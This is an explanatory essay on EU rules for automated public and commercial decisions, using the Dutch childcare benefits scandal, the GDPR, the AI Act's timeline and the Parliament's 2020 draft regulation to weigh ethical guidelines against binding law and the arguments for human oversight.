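# A binding ethical framework for algorithms and human oversight of automated decisions

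## Automated decisions and the EU laws that govern them

Public bodies and companies in the European Union use computer programs to decide who gets a benefit, a loan, a job interview or a bank account, or to advise the staff who decide. Two EU laws apply directly to this practice: the General Data Protection Regulation, in use since 2018, and the AI Act, which is taking effect in stages between 2025 and 2028. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is the best-documented European example of how such decisions can go wrong.

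### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of the cost of registered childcare for about 583,000 households. The benefits division of the tax administration pays this allowance before checking claims, so parents who claimed too much must pay money back. From 2011 the division focused increasingly on fraud, especially after a criminal gang collected benefits in the names of people it had brought over from Bulgaria. The most detailed account of the software is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation report by the national data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

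From 2013 the division used a risk classification model trained on past examples of correct and incorrect applications. Each month the model compared new applications and changes with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery. Every indicator carried points, and the total gave a score between 0 and 1. Officials manually checked the 100 applications with the highest scores. Draft awards became formal decisions automatically, except for a limited number of files held back for checks.

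The officials who received a selected file could check the data, phone the parent, ask for documents or invite the parent to the counter, and then approve or amend the award. Payment could be delayed in the meantime. But the officials could not see which indicators had produced the score, so they had no means of checking the model. The tax administration confirmed in writing that the official handling a case did not know why the system had selected it.

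One of the indicators was whether the applicant held Dutch nationality. The authority could document its use from March 2016 to October 2018. The tax administration said its use began in 2013, but nobody had documented the model's earlier training. Nationality has some bearing on the allowance because a foreign parent needs lawful residence. The authority found the indicator too crude for checking this, because the division could have combined nationality with municipal registration or a valid residence permit. Non-Dutch applicants ran a higher risk of a manual check without objective justification, which the authority called discriminatory. A second nationality, which figured heavily in the public debate, was never an indicator in the model, although the division kept such data unlawfully. The division said it dropped the nationality indicator because it no longer helped to predict errors,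 and did not cite legal objections. In July 2017 the tax administration told the authority that it did not select applicants for extra checks by nationality, and only in April 2019 did the division's director concede that its answers had been wrong or incomplete.

The official record does not support blaming the whole scandal on this model. The model sent officials 100 files a month, and the direct consequence of a high score was a delayed payment or a request for documents. The group investigations at the centre of the affair started instead with tips about childcare agencies suspected of organised fraud. A special team then examined the parents linked to an agency, looked up their nationalities and sometimes added their risk scores. In one case in 2014, it requested data on all 6,047 applicants of Ghanaian nationality.

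The treatment that followed was the main cause of families' ruin. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), a report by a committee of the Dutch House of Representatives, describes an "all or nothing" approach under which a parent who had made an error could have to pay back the entire allowance. The tax administration also took action against whole groups and accepted the risk of pursuing law-abiding parents who had no means of redress. Parents whom it accused of malice or gross negligence could not arrange a payment plan, and the law had no hardship clause. The committee blamed cabinet and parliament for that law, the administration for applying it as a mass process, and the administrative courts for upholding the harsh interpretation until October 2019. The committee's remit did not cover risk profiles, so its findings cannot establish how much the model contributed.

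NL Times (2020) reported that parents lost the allowance without being given reasons and then had to return what they had already received. Those who asked which information was false or missing often got no answer, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021). Counts of the victims vary by source and date. Dutch News' *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reported that at least 10,000 people were labelled as fraudsters and that some of them lost jobs, marriages and homes, while Amnesty wrote of tens of thousands falsely accused. NL Times' *Fraud witch hunt report finds Dutch gov’t was “blind to the people”* (2024) reported that the authorities took hundreds of children from their parents' homes as a result.

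The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021. That November, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2021) fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros for its handling of nationality data (IAPP, *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*). The authority also condemned a fraud blacklist of about a quarter of a million people; an anonymous tip alone could put someone on it, according to NL Times' *Dutch tax authorities seriously violated GDPR privacy law with blacklist*. When a second parliamentary inquiry reported in February 2024, many parents were still waiting for effective compensation, and one couple who had testified were still fighting to get their children back, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit victims criticise slow pace of redress* (2024). A few months later, the data protection authority concluded that "very little has changed" in government use of discriminatory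 algorithms (Dutch News, *Government still using discriminatory algorithms to collect data*, 2024).

### Terms and a running example

An *algorithm* is a defined series of steps that turns input into a result. Here the term covers both machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from examples, as the Dutch risk model did, and rule-based programs, in which people write the rules, such as "refuse if income exceeds the limit". The Dutch Tax and Customs Administration also uses this wide sense. It describes programs that calculate tax directly from the statute as algorithms, although it leaves them out of its public register. The wide sense is the right one for the affected public because applying a simple rule to a wrong income figure can lead to a family being refused, just as using a sophisticated model can.

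An *automated decision* is a decision about a person that a computer system produces, with or without machine learning. (The meaning in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation is narrower and depends on the absence of human involvement.) *Decision support* is a score, ranking or recommendation that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. The Dutch draft awards that became final each month without anyone looking at them were automated decisions, and the risk score was decision support. The distinction blurs when officials confirm every recommendation, because the system then effectively makes the decision.

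The *provider* of such a system develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses it in its own work. One organisation can be both, such as a tax office that commissions its own software. The *overseer* is the person assigned to watch the system's outputs and to correct, override or stop them, and the *affected person* is the one the decision is about. In the Dutch case, the official handling the selected file came closest to an overseer but could not see why the model had selected it.

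An invented example will help to test the rules and evidence. A benefits office buys a system from a software company. The system reads applications and proposes 2,000 refusals a month, and an official must confirm each one before the letter goes out. The company is the provider, the office is the deployer, the officials are the overseers and the applicants are the affected persons. With about twenty working days in a month, the office must handle about 100 proposed refusals a day. If four officials share the work, each has less than twenty minutes per file, even if they do nothing else. Unlike their Dutch counterparts, who received a file marked as risky and had to work out the answer, these officials see a proposed answer from the start.

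### The two main EU laws

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 25 May 2018. It covers the processing of personal data, whether the software is a neural network or a simple table of rules. The organisation that decides why and how to use the data, called the controller, needs a legal basis. It must treat people lawfully, fairly and transparently, and be able to demonstrate this. Individuals have the right to see their data, have mistakes corrected and complain to a supervisory authority, and Article 22 restricts certain decisions made without human involvement. In the invented example, the benefits office is the controller. Using the Dutch nationality indicator breached the general duties of lawfulness and fairness. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens explained that Article 22 did not apply, because officials checked the applications that the model selected.

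The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, regulates the same systems as products. It is based on the EU's power to harmonise the single market and uses tools from product safety law, such as technical standards and checks before sale. Its rules become stricter as the risk increases. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, describes four levels, from minimal through limited and high risk to a top level of nine banned practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems are legal but must meet detailed requirements, including, under Article 14, that people can oversee them. High-risk uses include recruitment, credit scoring and access to essential public services, so the invented refusal system would very probably be high-risk if it counts as an AI system at all. The amended Act's list of system types includes "expert and knowledge-based systems", so a rule-based program is not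 excluded merely because it has learned nothing from data, though this does not mean that every income calculator is covered.

Both laws are regulations, so they apply directly in every member state, and a person can invoke them before a national court without waiting for a national statute. A directive, by contrast, sets a result that each state must achieve through its own legislation, so the details differ from country to country. The GDPR is a regulation, for example, while the parallel data protection rules for police and prosecutors are in a directive, (EU) 2016/680. Regulations still leave some rules to the states. Under the AI Act, for instance, each state sets its own rules on penalties within the Act's limits.

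### When the AI Act's duties begin

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its rules start to apply at different times. In November 2025 the Commission proposed to postpone the high-risk rules, mainly because the technical standards and the national authorities were late. The proposal tied the new dates to the availability of standards, with fixed dates only as a fallback. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, reports that the technology industry association CCIA Europe wanted fixed dates for certainty, while the consumer organisation BEUC worried about the delay itself. The legislators chose fixed dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Union, 2026).

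Sources differ on when the Parliament and the Council adopted that regulation. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 29 May 2026. The Official Journal, which is authoritative, records the Parliament's position on 16 June and the Council's decision on 29 June. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026, the day it was signed, and appeared in the Journal on 24 July. It entered into force three days later, which a law firm's summary, Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, confirms.

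| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models; governance |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other provisions, except the postponed high-risk rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems listed by use in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
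| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in regulated products under Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

The benefits office's refusal system falls under Annex III, whose high-risk rules begin to apply on 2 December 2027. As the last row shows, a high-risk system already in service before its rules begin to apply comes under them only if its design changes significantly afterwards. For systems intended for public authorities, this exemption ends on 2 August 2030. An office that installs its refusal system in the autumn of 2027 and does not significantly change the design could therefore run it for almost three years before the high-risk duties apply. Until then, its applicants depend on the GDPR, equality law and national administrative law.

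Dutch parents had most of those protections too. Data protection law already prohibited the way the tax administration used nationality, and officials with the power to correct an award looked at every file the model sent them. Yet the indicator stayed in use for at least two and a half years. What turns an ethical principle such as fairness into a duty that someone can enforce in time? What could a further framework add to existing EU and national law? How can anyone guarantee that the official who confirms a refusal can stop a wrong one?

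## From ethical guidelines to binding rules

*Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) reports that public bodies and companies had published at least 84 sets of ethical principles for AI by 2019. Many share the same few values, such as fairness and respect for people's autonomy. Hardly anyone rejects these values, but they give a family that loses its benefit no grounds to sue. The family needs a rule that an authority or a court can enforce against a named party.

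### Seven questions for a binding rule

Whether a text is binding in practice depends on how it answers seven questions:

1. Whom does it bind?
2. What must they do?
3. What standard must they reach?
4. What record proves that they reached it?
5. Who checks?
6. What sanction follows a breach?
7. What remedy does the affected person get?

The principle "respect human autonomy" answers none of them. Suppose a legislator wants to turn it into a rule for the invented benefits office.

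The software company decides whether the screen shows the reasons for a proposed refusal, and the office decides how many files each official gets. The rule must therefore bind each for what it controls. The legislator must also choose which action to require, since respecting autonomy could mean hearing applicants before a refusal, letting them opt out of the system, or having an official decide. If the legislator chooses the last option, the official must read the application and the evidence before confirming a refusal and must be free to override the system.

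That still doesn't settle how carefully an official must review a decision, because an official can open a file and confirm it ten seconds later. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) warns that organisations and affected people may both wrongly assume that human operators will catch every anomaly. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, describes possible tests ranging from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether the oversight works. A checklist can establish that the office has appointed an official. To test whether the official stops wrong refusals, the office could mix files with known errors into the ordinary work and require officials to catch, say, nine in ten.

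The record would then consist of those results and a log of what each official opened, what they decided and the reason they recorded. An outside authority should be able to read the log directly, because an office's own account can be wrong, as the Dutch tax administration's was in 2017.

Fining a public office mostly moves taxpayers' money from one public account to another, so an order to switch the system off may have more effect. Neither sanction helps the applicant who fell behind with the rent, so the remedy has to include a new decision, back payment and compensation for the loss. A gap in one part of the rules can make the others ineffective. Without a log, for example, the authority cannot prove the breach and so has no ground for a sanction.

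### The 2019 guidelines and the case for soft law

Soft law consists of guidelines, codes and principles that nobody can be compelled to follow. The main European example for AI is the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which the High-Level Expert Group on AI published on 8 April 2019. The European Commission set up the group, but it was independent, as Ó Fathaigh (2019) notes in *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. The experts started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. From these they derived seven requirements, beginning with human agency and oversight. AI systems should support people's own decisions and allow human oversight, according to *Human agency and oversight*, a guidance page from the EU research project PANELFIT.

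The group also described three modes of oversight, which the law firm Pinsent Masons summarises. With a "human in the loop", a person can intervene throughout. With a "human on the loop", people intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. A "human in command" oversees the system's overall activity and decides when and how to use it. The benefits office could pick any of the three and claim to follow the guidelines. The legislators call the seven requirements non-binding in *Recital 27*, part of the AI Act's explanatory preamble.

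Ethical guidelines are still worth having, partly because they can be written quickly. According to the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the experts published a first draft in December 2018, consulted interested parties and delivered the revised version in March 2019. The AI Act's rules for systems like the benefits office's begin to apply in December 2027, more than eight years later. Guidelines are also easier to change, whereas the EU needed a new regulation just to move the AI Act's dates.

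Soft law can also set higher standards than a legislature could reasonably enforce. For example, an office may obey every rule and still send refusals that people with poor literacy cannot understand, or never phone an applicant who has obviously forgotten a document. Soft law can also provide a basis for legislation, as it did with human oversight, which moved from the 2019 guidelines into Article 14 of the AI Act.

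### Why critics wanted law

Mittelstadt bases his criticism on a comparison with medicine, because many AI principles closely resemble the four classic principles of medical ethics. He argues that those principles work for doctors because so much else supports them. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a legal duty to act in the patient's interest. Long experience, including scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis study, has produced detailed rules of conduct. Ethics committees apply the principles to difficult cases, and negligent doctors can be sued for malpractice or lose their licence. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. They come from many disciplines, lack proven methods for turning principles into design, and in most countries need no licence.

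This comparison fits the software company better than the benefits office. Mittelstadt concedes that public institutions may have an implicit commitment to the public interest, but the Dutch tax administration's commitment did not protect the families.

His stronger evidence concerns codes of conduct. In one study, the ethics code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, had little effect on the decisions of software engineers and students. A meta-analysis found that merely having a code made no discernible difference to unethical behaviour. Codes had an effect only where organisations built them into their culture and actively enforced them. Much of this research concerns work outside computing. It also supports enforcement in general, which an employer can provide without a statute, so it does not by itself show that legislation is needed.

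Some critics go further and speak of "ethics washing", the use of voluntary principles to look responsible and delay regulation. Mittelstadt finds the suspicion difficult to dismiss. A company can sign a code without enforceable duties and carry on as before, while improving its reputation and giving policymakers a reason not to legislate. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who sat on the EU expert group, made this charge against the group's guidelines in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* in April 2019. He had been asked to help draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, and he objected that the group had softened them into "critical concerns".

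Metzinger's account is evidence that the guidelines became weaker, but the European record gives less support to the charge of delay. When the Commission set up the group in 2018, it was not planning new regulation. The group pointed out gaps in the law, civil society organisations pressed for mandatory rules, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed the AI Act.

Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an expert body appointed by the federal government, had already called for legislation in October 2019. It concluded that ethical principles could not replace regulation, especially where fundamental rights were at stake. It proposed five levels of risk for algorithmic systems. Systems at the lowest level would need no special rules, those in between would face duties such as transparency and approval before use, and those at the highest level would be banned.

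### The European Parliament's draft regulation

A year later, the European Parliament made the fullest attempt to turn AI ethics into binding law. On 20 October 2020 it adopted a complete draft regulation by 559 votes to 44, with 88 abstentions, according to its official summary, *Framework of ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies* (2020). The Parliament cannot formally propose EU laws, so it attached the draft, which never had legal force, to a resolution asking the Commission to propose one.

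In the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on a framework of ethical aspects* (2020), the Legal Affairs Committee called the expert group's guidance a good starting point but said it could not ensure fair conduct. The committee argued that common principles are "only efficient where they are also enshrined in law" and where it is clear who monitors compliance. Evas (2020) also made an economic case in *European framework on ethical aspects of artificial intelligence, robotics and related technologies*, a study for the Parliament, arguing that common legislation could boost the single market and make the EU a global standard-setter.

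Members disagreed about how much to make compulsory. Mick Wallace wanted the Parliament to state that an ethical framework was no substitute for wide-ranging binding regulation, because truly ethical AI would inevitably conflict with the pursuit of profit (Parltrack, *19 Amendments of Mick WALLACE related to 2020/2012(INL)*). Axel Voss proposed a labelling scheme that developers could join voluntarily (Parltrack, *Activities of Axel VOSS related to 2020/2012(INL)*). The committee's report also calls for labels but leaves out the word "voluntarily".

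The articles that the European Parliament (2020) adopted match the committee's text in substance and differ mainly in their cross-references. The committee's version cites an "Article 7bis" that does not exist and repeatedly gives the wrong number for the article on supervisory authorities. The adopted text corrects these errors, although its Romanian version still refers to Article 20 for powers that Article 21 governs.

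Article 5 requires people to develop and use all AI, robotics and related technologies with full respect for human dignity, autonomy and safety. The stricter duties cover only high-risk technology, which an annex defines by combining sectors with uses. The benefits office's system would qualify because the annex lists social security services as a sector and the allocation of public funds as a use.

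Article 7 requires high-risk technology to guarantee "full human oversight at any time" and to allow people to regain control, if necessary by halting the system. The draft does not define oversight. For the benefits office, the phrase could mean that an official examines every proposed refusal, or only that somebody can always switch the system off.

Article 8 is more concrete. Systems must be secure, reliable, accurate and easily explainable, have a fall-back plan, and indicate how likely errors are when they cannot be avoided. Whoever is responsible for a system must be able to demonstrate to the authorities that it meets these requirements.

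Article 9 requires software and data to be "unbiased" and prohibits discrimination on many grounds, including citizenship and economic status. The Dutch nationality indicator would therefore have needed a justification. Every means-tested benefit depends on economic status, so the benefits office would have to rely on the exception for differences that are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

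The next articles cover a broader range of subjects. Article 10 requires high-risk technology to respect workers' rights, avoid widening the gender gap and promote quality education, though it is unclear how some systems, such as one for refusing benefits, could promote education. Article 11 requires authorities to assess environmental sustainability. Article 12 allows only public authorities to use remote biometric identification in public places, and only for a substantial public interest. Article 13 gives people and companies the right to seek redress for harm caused by a breach. *EP's Resolutions on Ethical Framework, Civil Liability and Intellectual Property Rights* reports that the detailed rules on liability were in a separate resolution of the same day.

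The draft makes public authorities responsible for checking compliance. Each member state would designate an independent supervisor to decide which systems are high-risk (Article 14), assess whether those systems comply, and monitor them afterwards (Article 15). A system that passed would receive a European certificate of ethical compliance (Article 16), and providers of less risky systems could also apply for one. Anyone who suspected a breach could report it to the supervisor, which would have to carry out an assessment (Article 18). The EU's whistleblower directive would protect employees who reported breaches (Article 19).

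### Gaps in the draft

The draft is strongest on who does the checking and weakest on sanctions. It contains no schedule of fines and does not expressly empower the supervisor to order a failing system out of use. Member states would have to "take all measures necessary" to implement the rules. These measures could include penalties, which might then differ from country to country.

It is also unclear who must do what. Article 8 makes "the developer, deployer or user" responsible for compliance, and because it says "or", the software company and the benefits office could each claim that the other is responsible. The preamble divides the tasks more sensibly, giving design to developers and proper use to deployers, but a preamble does not itself create duties.

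The duty to be unbiased is the hardest to set a standard for. The draft defines bias as a "prejudiced personal or social perception", but software has no perceptions. A supervisor would have to look at results instead, and results can be fair by one measure and unfair by another.

Suppose the benefits office receives 1,000 applications from each of two districts. In the first district, 500 applicants are ineligible, and in the second, 200 are. In both districts, the system catches 80% of the ineligible applicants, and 80% of its proposed refusals are correct.

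| | First district | Second district |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible applicants | 500 | 800 |
| Ineligible applicants | 500 | 200 |
| Proposed refusals | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, correct | 400 | 160 |
| Of these, wrong | 100 | 40 |
| Share of eligible applicants wrongly proposed for refusal | 20% | 5% |

An official would find the proposals equally reliable in both districts, but an eligible applicant in the first district is four times as likely to face a wrong proposal. The office cannot equalise all these measures at once as long as the system makes mistakes and the districts have different shares of ineligible applicants. A supervisor can judge whether the system meets a given measure, but Article 9 does not specify which measure to use.

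### What the AI Act kept and dropped

The AI Act keeps much of the draft's structure: strict duties for listed high-risk uses, human oversight, documentation, national authorities and protection for whistleblowers. But it differs from the draft on several of the seven questions.

| Question | Parliament's draft (2020) | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | "Developer, deployer or user" | Provider and deployer, with separate duties |
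| What must they do? | Guarantee full oversight, avoid bias, meet social and environmental aims | Make oversight possible and carry it out, examine data for bias, manage risks |
| What standard? | Often absolute ("full", "unbiased") | Mostly relative to the risk, with technical standards for detail |
| What record? | Documentation that authorities can audit | Technical documentation and automatic logs |
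| Who checks? | A public authority assesses each high-risk system | For most listed uses the provider assesses its own system; authorities can step in later |
| What sanction? | No fines in the text | Fines |
| What remedy? | A right to seek redress | A right to complain to an authority and, for some decisions, to an explanation |

The AI Act's wording on oversight is more modest than the earlier "full human oversight at any time". Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, and the oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks. This is easier to apply, though a supervisor still has to decide what counts as effective. The Act dropped the certificate of ethical compliance and left environmental sustainability largely to voluntary codes.

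The biggest change is in who checks a system before it goes into use. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, the company that sells the refusal system assesses it and declares it compliant. Among the uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor, and not always. This leaves the judgment to the party that profits from a favourable result. The Parliament's model, however, would have needed enough qualified staff in every member state to examine each recruitment tool, credit score and benefits system. The EU has since postponed the high-risk rules, partly because national authorities were not ready, which suggests that compulsory public assessment would have led to long queues or superficial checks.

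### Should ethical principles become law?

The case for legislation begins with incentives. A benefits office saves time when its officials confirm proposals quickly, and the software company may earn nothing extra for a screen that explains them well. Applicants suffer the consequences of errors and cannot take their claims to a competing office. Reputation and conscience do give people reasons to act more carefully, but Mittelstadt observes that reputational risk matters only while the public is watching, and that employees who put the public interest before their company often suffer personally for it.

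The next premise is that enforceable duties restrain these incentives better than voluntary ones. The research on codes supports this, but the Dutch scandal is a reason not to rely on legal force alone, because the fine came three years after the tax administration had dropped the nationality indicator. A duty protects people in time only if someone can discover a breach while the system is still running.

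Legislators must also be able to write moral principles as rules that outsiders can apply. Courts have long applied open standards such as reasonable care, and the GDPR's general duty of fairness was enough to condemn the nationality indicator, even though critics object that words like "fair" are too vague. But when a rule is vague, companies and officials do not know in advance what the law requires, and affected people may wait years for a judgment. A general duty therefore works best alongside specific ones, such as keeping a log or giving officials access to the reasons for a proposal.

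Moral disagreement is harder to answer. Mittelstadt calls fairness an "essentially contested" concept, one that people interpret differently because of their wider political and philosophical beliefs. Putting the word into a statute does not resolve that disagreement. The Parliament's draft may have won its large majority partly because members could vote for "unbiased" systems without deciding which errors matter most. Legislators still have to make that decision, and they can do so legitimately because voters can replace them.

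Legal duties could also reduce ethics to box-ticking. Mittelstadt reports that people often follow codes in letter rather than spirit, and a statute with a compulsory form could have the same result. A duty to test officials with known errors would be harder to meet only on paper, although any measure can be gamed. If the authority counted overrides, for example, a manager could tell officials to override a few proposals each day. Guidelines remain useful because they can address conduct that no authority could sensibly measure.

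Finally, documentation and testing may cost a small supplier with one client almost as much as a supplier with a hundred. The committee therefore asked for proportionate rules and the reuse of existing tools, such as the impact assessments that the GDPR requires for risky data processing. Article 18 of the draft would also require supervisors to give small companies guidance and support. This is easier to defend than an exemption, which would leave applicants with less protection just because their benefits office had bought its software from a small company.

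## Reasons for keeping people in charge of decisions

The Parliament's draft and the AI Act both require human oversight of high-risk systems. To turn that requirement into precise duties, a legislator has to know why a person should be involved. People may catch errors, judge a case on its own merits, be subject to the law as the applicant is, or answer for the outcome. All of these reasons have critics. The most thorough criticism is *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the American law professor Aziz Huq (2020). Huq examines decisions that public authorities make in large numbers, such as those on welfare and bail, and finds no justification for a general right to have a human make them.

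### Catching what the system misses

Developers decide in advance which facts a system will consider, but applicants' lives contain facts that nobody anticipated. An official who reads the file or phones the applicant can notice these, so an official should check a decision before it does harm. Huq retells data scientist Cathy O'Neil's account of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. Nobody caught the mistake until one conscientious person looked into the result.

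However, people who correct errors also make them. Suppose 40 of the 2,000 refusals proposed each month at the benefits office are wrong. Officials check every file and reverse 20 of the wrong refusals, but they also override 2% of the 1,960 correct ones and so approve about 39 ineligible people. The office now makes about 59 errors a month instead of 40.

Whether this is worse depends on how much each kind of error matters. A wrongly refused family may lose its home, while a wrong payment uses money that, as Huq points out, could have gone to someone in need. With these figures, the checks do more good than harm only if a wrong refusal is at least about twice as bad as a wrong payment. The figures are invented, but Huq cites several studies in which probation officers' overrides made risk predictions less accurate.

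Checking only the refusals that applicants contest doesn't solve the problem, because the people who appeal aren't necessarily the ones the system has wronged. Huq expects wealth, education and social class to predict who complains. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of wealthy parents who contest low grades their children deserved and persuade a fallible human to raise them.

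Huq also argues that if a system lacks a relevant fact, its developers should add that fact for everyone, because correcting decisions one applicant at a time leaves the faulty system in place. A defender of human review can reply that somebody has to notice the missing fact first. Huq accepts that individual checks may help to diagnose wider faults, but officials could examine a sample of files for that purpose. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) defend human judgment in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, but even they expect the argument from error correction to "wear thin as technology evolves".

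### Judging a person's own case

Suppose two applicants each send in a form three weeks late. One forgot, and the other was looking after her dying father. A system that records only the delay must treat them alike. Its developers could add a field for family illness, but later applicants may have reasons the developers did not anticipate.

The argument from individual justice generalises this example. A person deserves a decision on the merits of their own case. Any algorithm gives the same result to everyone with the same recorded features. Adding features makes these groups smaller, but the algorithm still judges each applicant as a member of a group. Only a person can take account of a reason that nobody had turned into a feature. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, therefore concludes that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice. German lawyers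 call this ideal *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, justice in the particular case.

Automation can also alter the nature of a decision, because automated decisions often rely on quantifiable data and exclude the rest (Solove and Matsumi, 2024). For example, an official might consider whether a family is in hardship, while an automated system might check whether the family is more than three months behind with the rent.

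However, the law often generalises on purpose. Huq notes that rules on benefits eligibility often list the only facts an official may consider. If a statute sets an income limit, an official who makes an exception for a sympathetic applicant breaks the law. Discretion can also make outcomes depend on who decides. In 2005 the US Supreme Court ruled that the federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, were no longer binding. Differences between judges' sentences then grew sharply. According to one study that Huq cites, being assigned a harsh judge could add six months to an offender's prison sentence. Some research found that racial disparities grew too.

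Binns recognises the tension between human judgment and consistency, and the risk that offices will apply that judgment unevenly. For example, an articulate applicant might get a sympathetic hearing while everyone else gets the automated decision.

The best reply is to limit the claim to questions that the law leaves open, such as whether an applicant had a good excuse for a late form. This is compatible with the position of Huq, who would not use machines for decisions that involve morally charged judgments. Consistency also depends on judgment, because someone has to decide which cases are alike. The philosopher Zimmermann argues that in a society with deep structural injustices, algorithms cannot model this similarity well enough without human deliberation. For instance, two applicants may have the same gap in their work history, one because of a long holiday and the other because of discrimination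 by employers.

*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) suggests three factors for judging whether a rule respects people who do not fit it: individualization, uncertainty and harm. A benefits office could use them to decide which files need an official's full attention. The official would first review refusals that rest on sparse or doubtful information and would leave a family without food.

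The claim to individual treatment is probably stronger in criminal law than in decisions about benefits. Sabera argues in *Beyond “Fairness”* that even fair and accurate predictions infringe an offender's right to be treated as an individual, because punishment should not exceed what the person deserves. Eligibility for a benefit usually depends on present facts such as income. But the Dutch risk model selected parents for checks because they resembled earlier applicants who had made errors, which is much closer to what Sabera criticises.

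### A decider who could stand in the same place

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson want a defence of human judgment that would hold even if machines produced better results. Their argument runs as follows:

1. In a democracy, those who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgment themselves.
2. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its income, so it can never be in the position of the person it judges.
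3. Some judgments should therefore stay with humans, however good the machines become.

They call this ideal *role-reversibility*, and write that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. Their main example is the criminal jury, whose members could one day be defendants and can look at the accused and think "there but for the grace of god".

*Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2023) argues that reversible roles matter only as a means to further ends, which AI judges might achieve without them. For example, if exposing judges to their own laws is meant to make them careful, rigorous testing might make a machine just as careful.

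Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that judges who could be in the defendant's place find it easier to show mercy, which they think is impossible to automate even in principle. According to *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), UConn School of Law's summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, this is because justice concerns what people deserve, whereas mercy is by definition undeserved, and legal rules cannot fully explain it.

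Huq answers that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. That is a good objection to an individual right, but a legislature can still leave room for mercy without promising it to anyone.

Many people would say more simply that it is undignified to be judged by a machine. Huq is wary of the word "dignity", which US Supreme Court justices have used in five senses, according to a 2011 survey. An interview can also be humiliating, because the official may rush, dislike the applicant or air the applicant's failings. Some people would rather enter their debts in a form than explain them to a stranger.

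Officials in the benefits office have steady salaries and may never need the benefit they refuse, so the decision may affect them little more than it affects the software. A panel that included former claimants would satisfy the principle better.

### Someone to answer for the decision

When a public office refuses a benefit, it exercises power over the applicant. Whoever exercises such power should be able to justify its use and should face consequences for misusing it. Software cannot justify a decision or face consequences in any sense that would satisfy a court, so a person or an organisation must do both. Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, similarly describes accountability as requiring the law to assign responsibility when someone breaks the rules and to give the affected person effective redress.

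People struggle to answer for decisions they cannot explain. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. According to *Between Humans and Machines* (Biber, 2024), the judgment quotes an official advisory opinion on self-learning systems. The opinion warns that the user of such a system does not understand why it finds a link, and that an authority relying on it even in part cannot properly justify its decisions. The Dutch officials who never learned why the risk model had selected a file were in much the same position.

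*John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (Ebrahimi Afrouzi, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI that accurately predicts how a good judge would decide. Its answer would still come from correlations, such as syntax patterns in legal texts, and would lack the reasons that a valid decision needs.

Huq replies that human minds are opaque too, and that public authorities give no reasons for many decisions. Both points are true, but an applicant's lawyer can question an official and compare the stated reason with the file. That comparison can expose a bad reason even if nobody can know what the official thought.

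A more practical objection is that accountability does not require an official to review every file. Under the GDPR, the benefits office remains responsible whether or not anyone reads the applications. Adding a reviewer may even weaken accountability if managers can blame a junior official who had less than twenty minutes per file. Levitina also warns that reviewers may lack knowledge, bring their own biases, or trust the system too much or too little. The argument from accountability therefore supports having a named person with real power over the system and a checkable reason for each refusal, but it does not show that this person must make each decision.

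### A right to a better machine

Human review also takes time. If a proper check takes an hour, checking 2,000 proposed refusals a month takes 2,000 hours. Four officials working eight hours a day for twenty days can check only 640. The other 1,360 applicants must wait, including some who are eligible and have no money in the meantime.

People can also reject a useful system because they prefer human judgment. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a machine-learning tool that was very good at finding defective water pipes. Huq reports that people found far fewer without it. Huq also cites research on domestic violence cases in which machine-led decisions could have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%, although other researchers doubt that anyone can predict whether a particular person will be violent.

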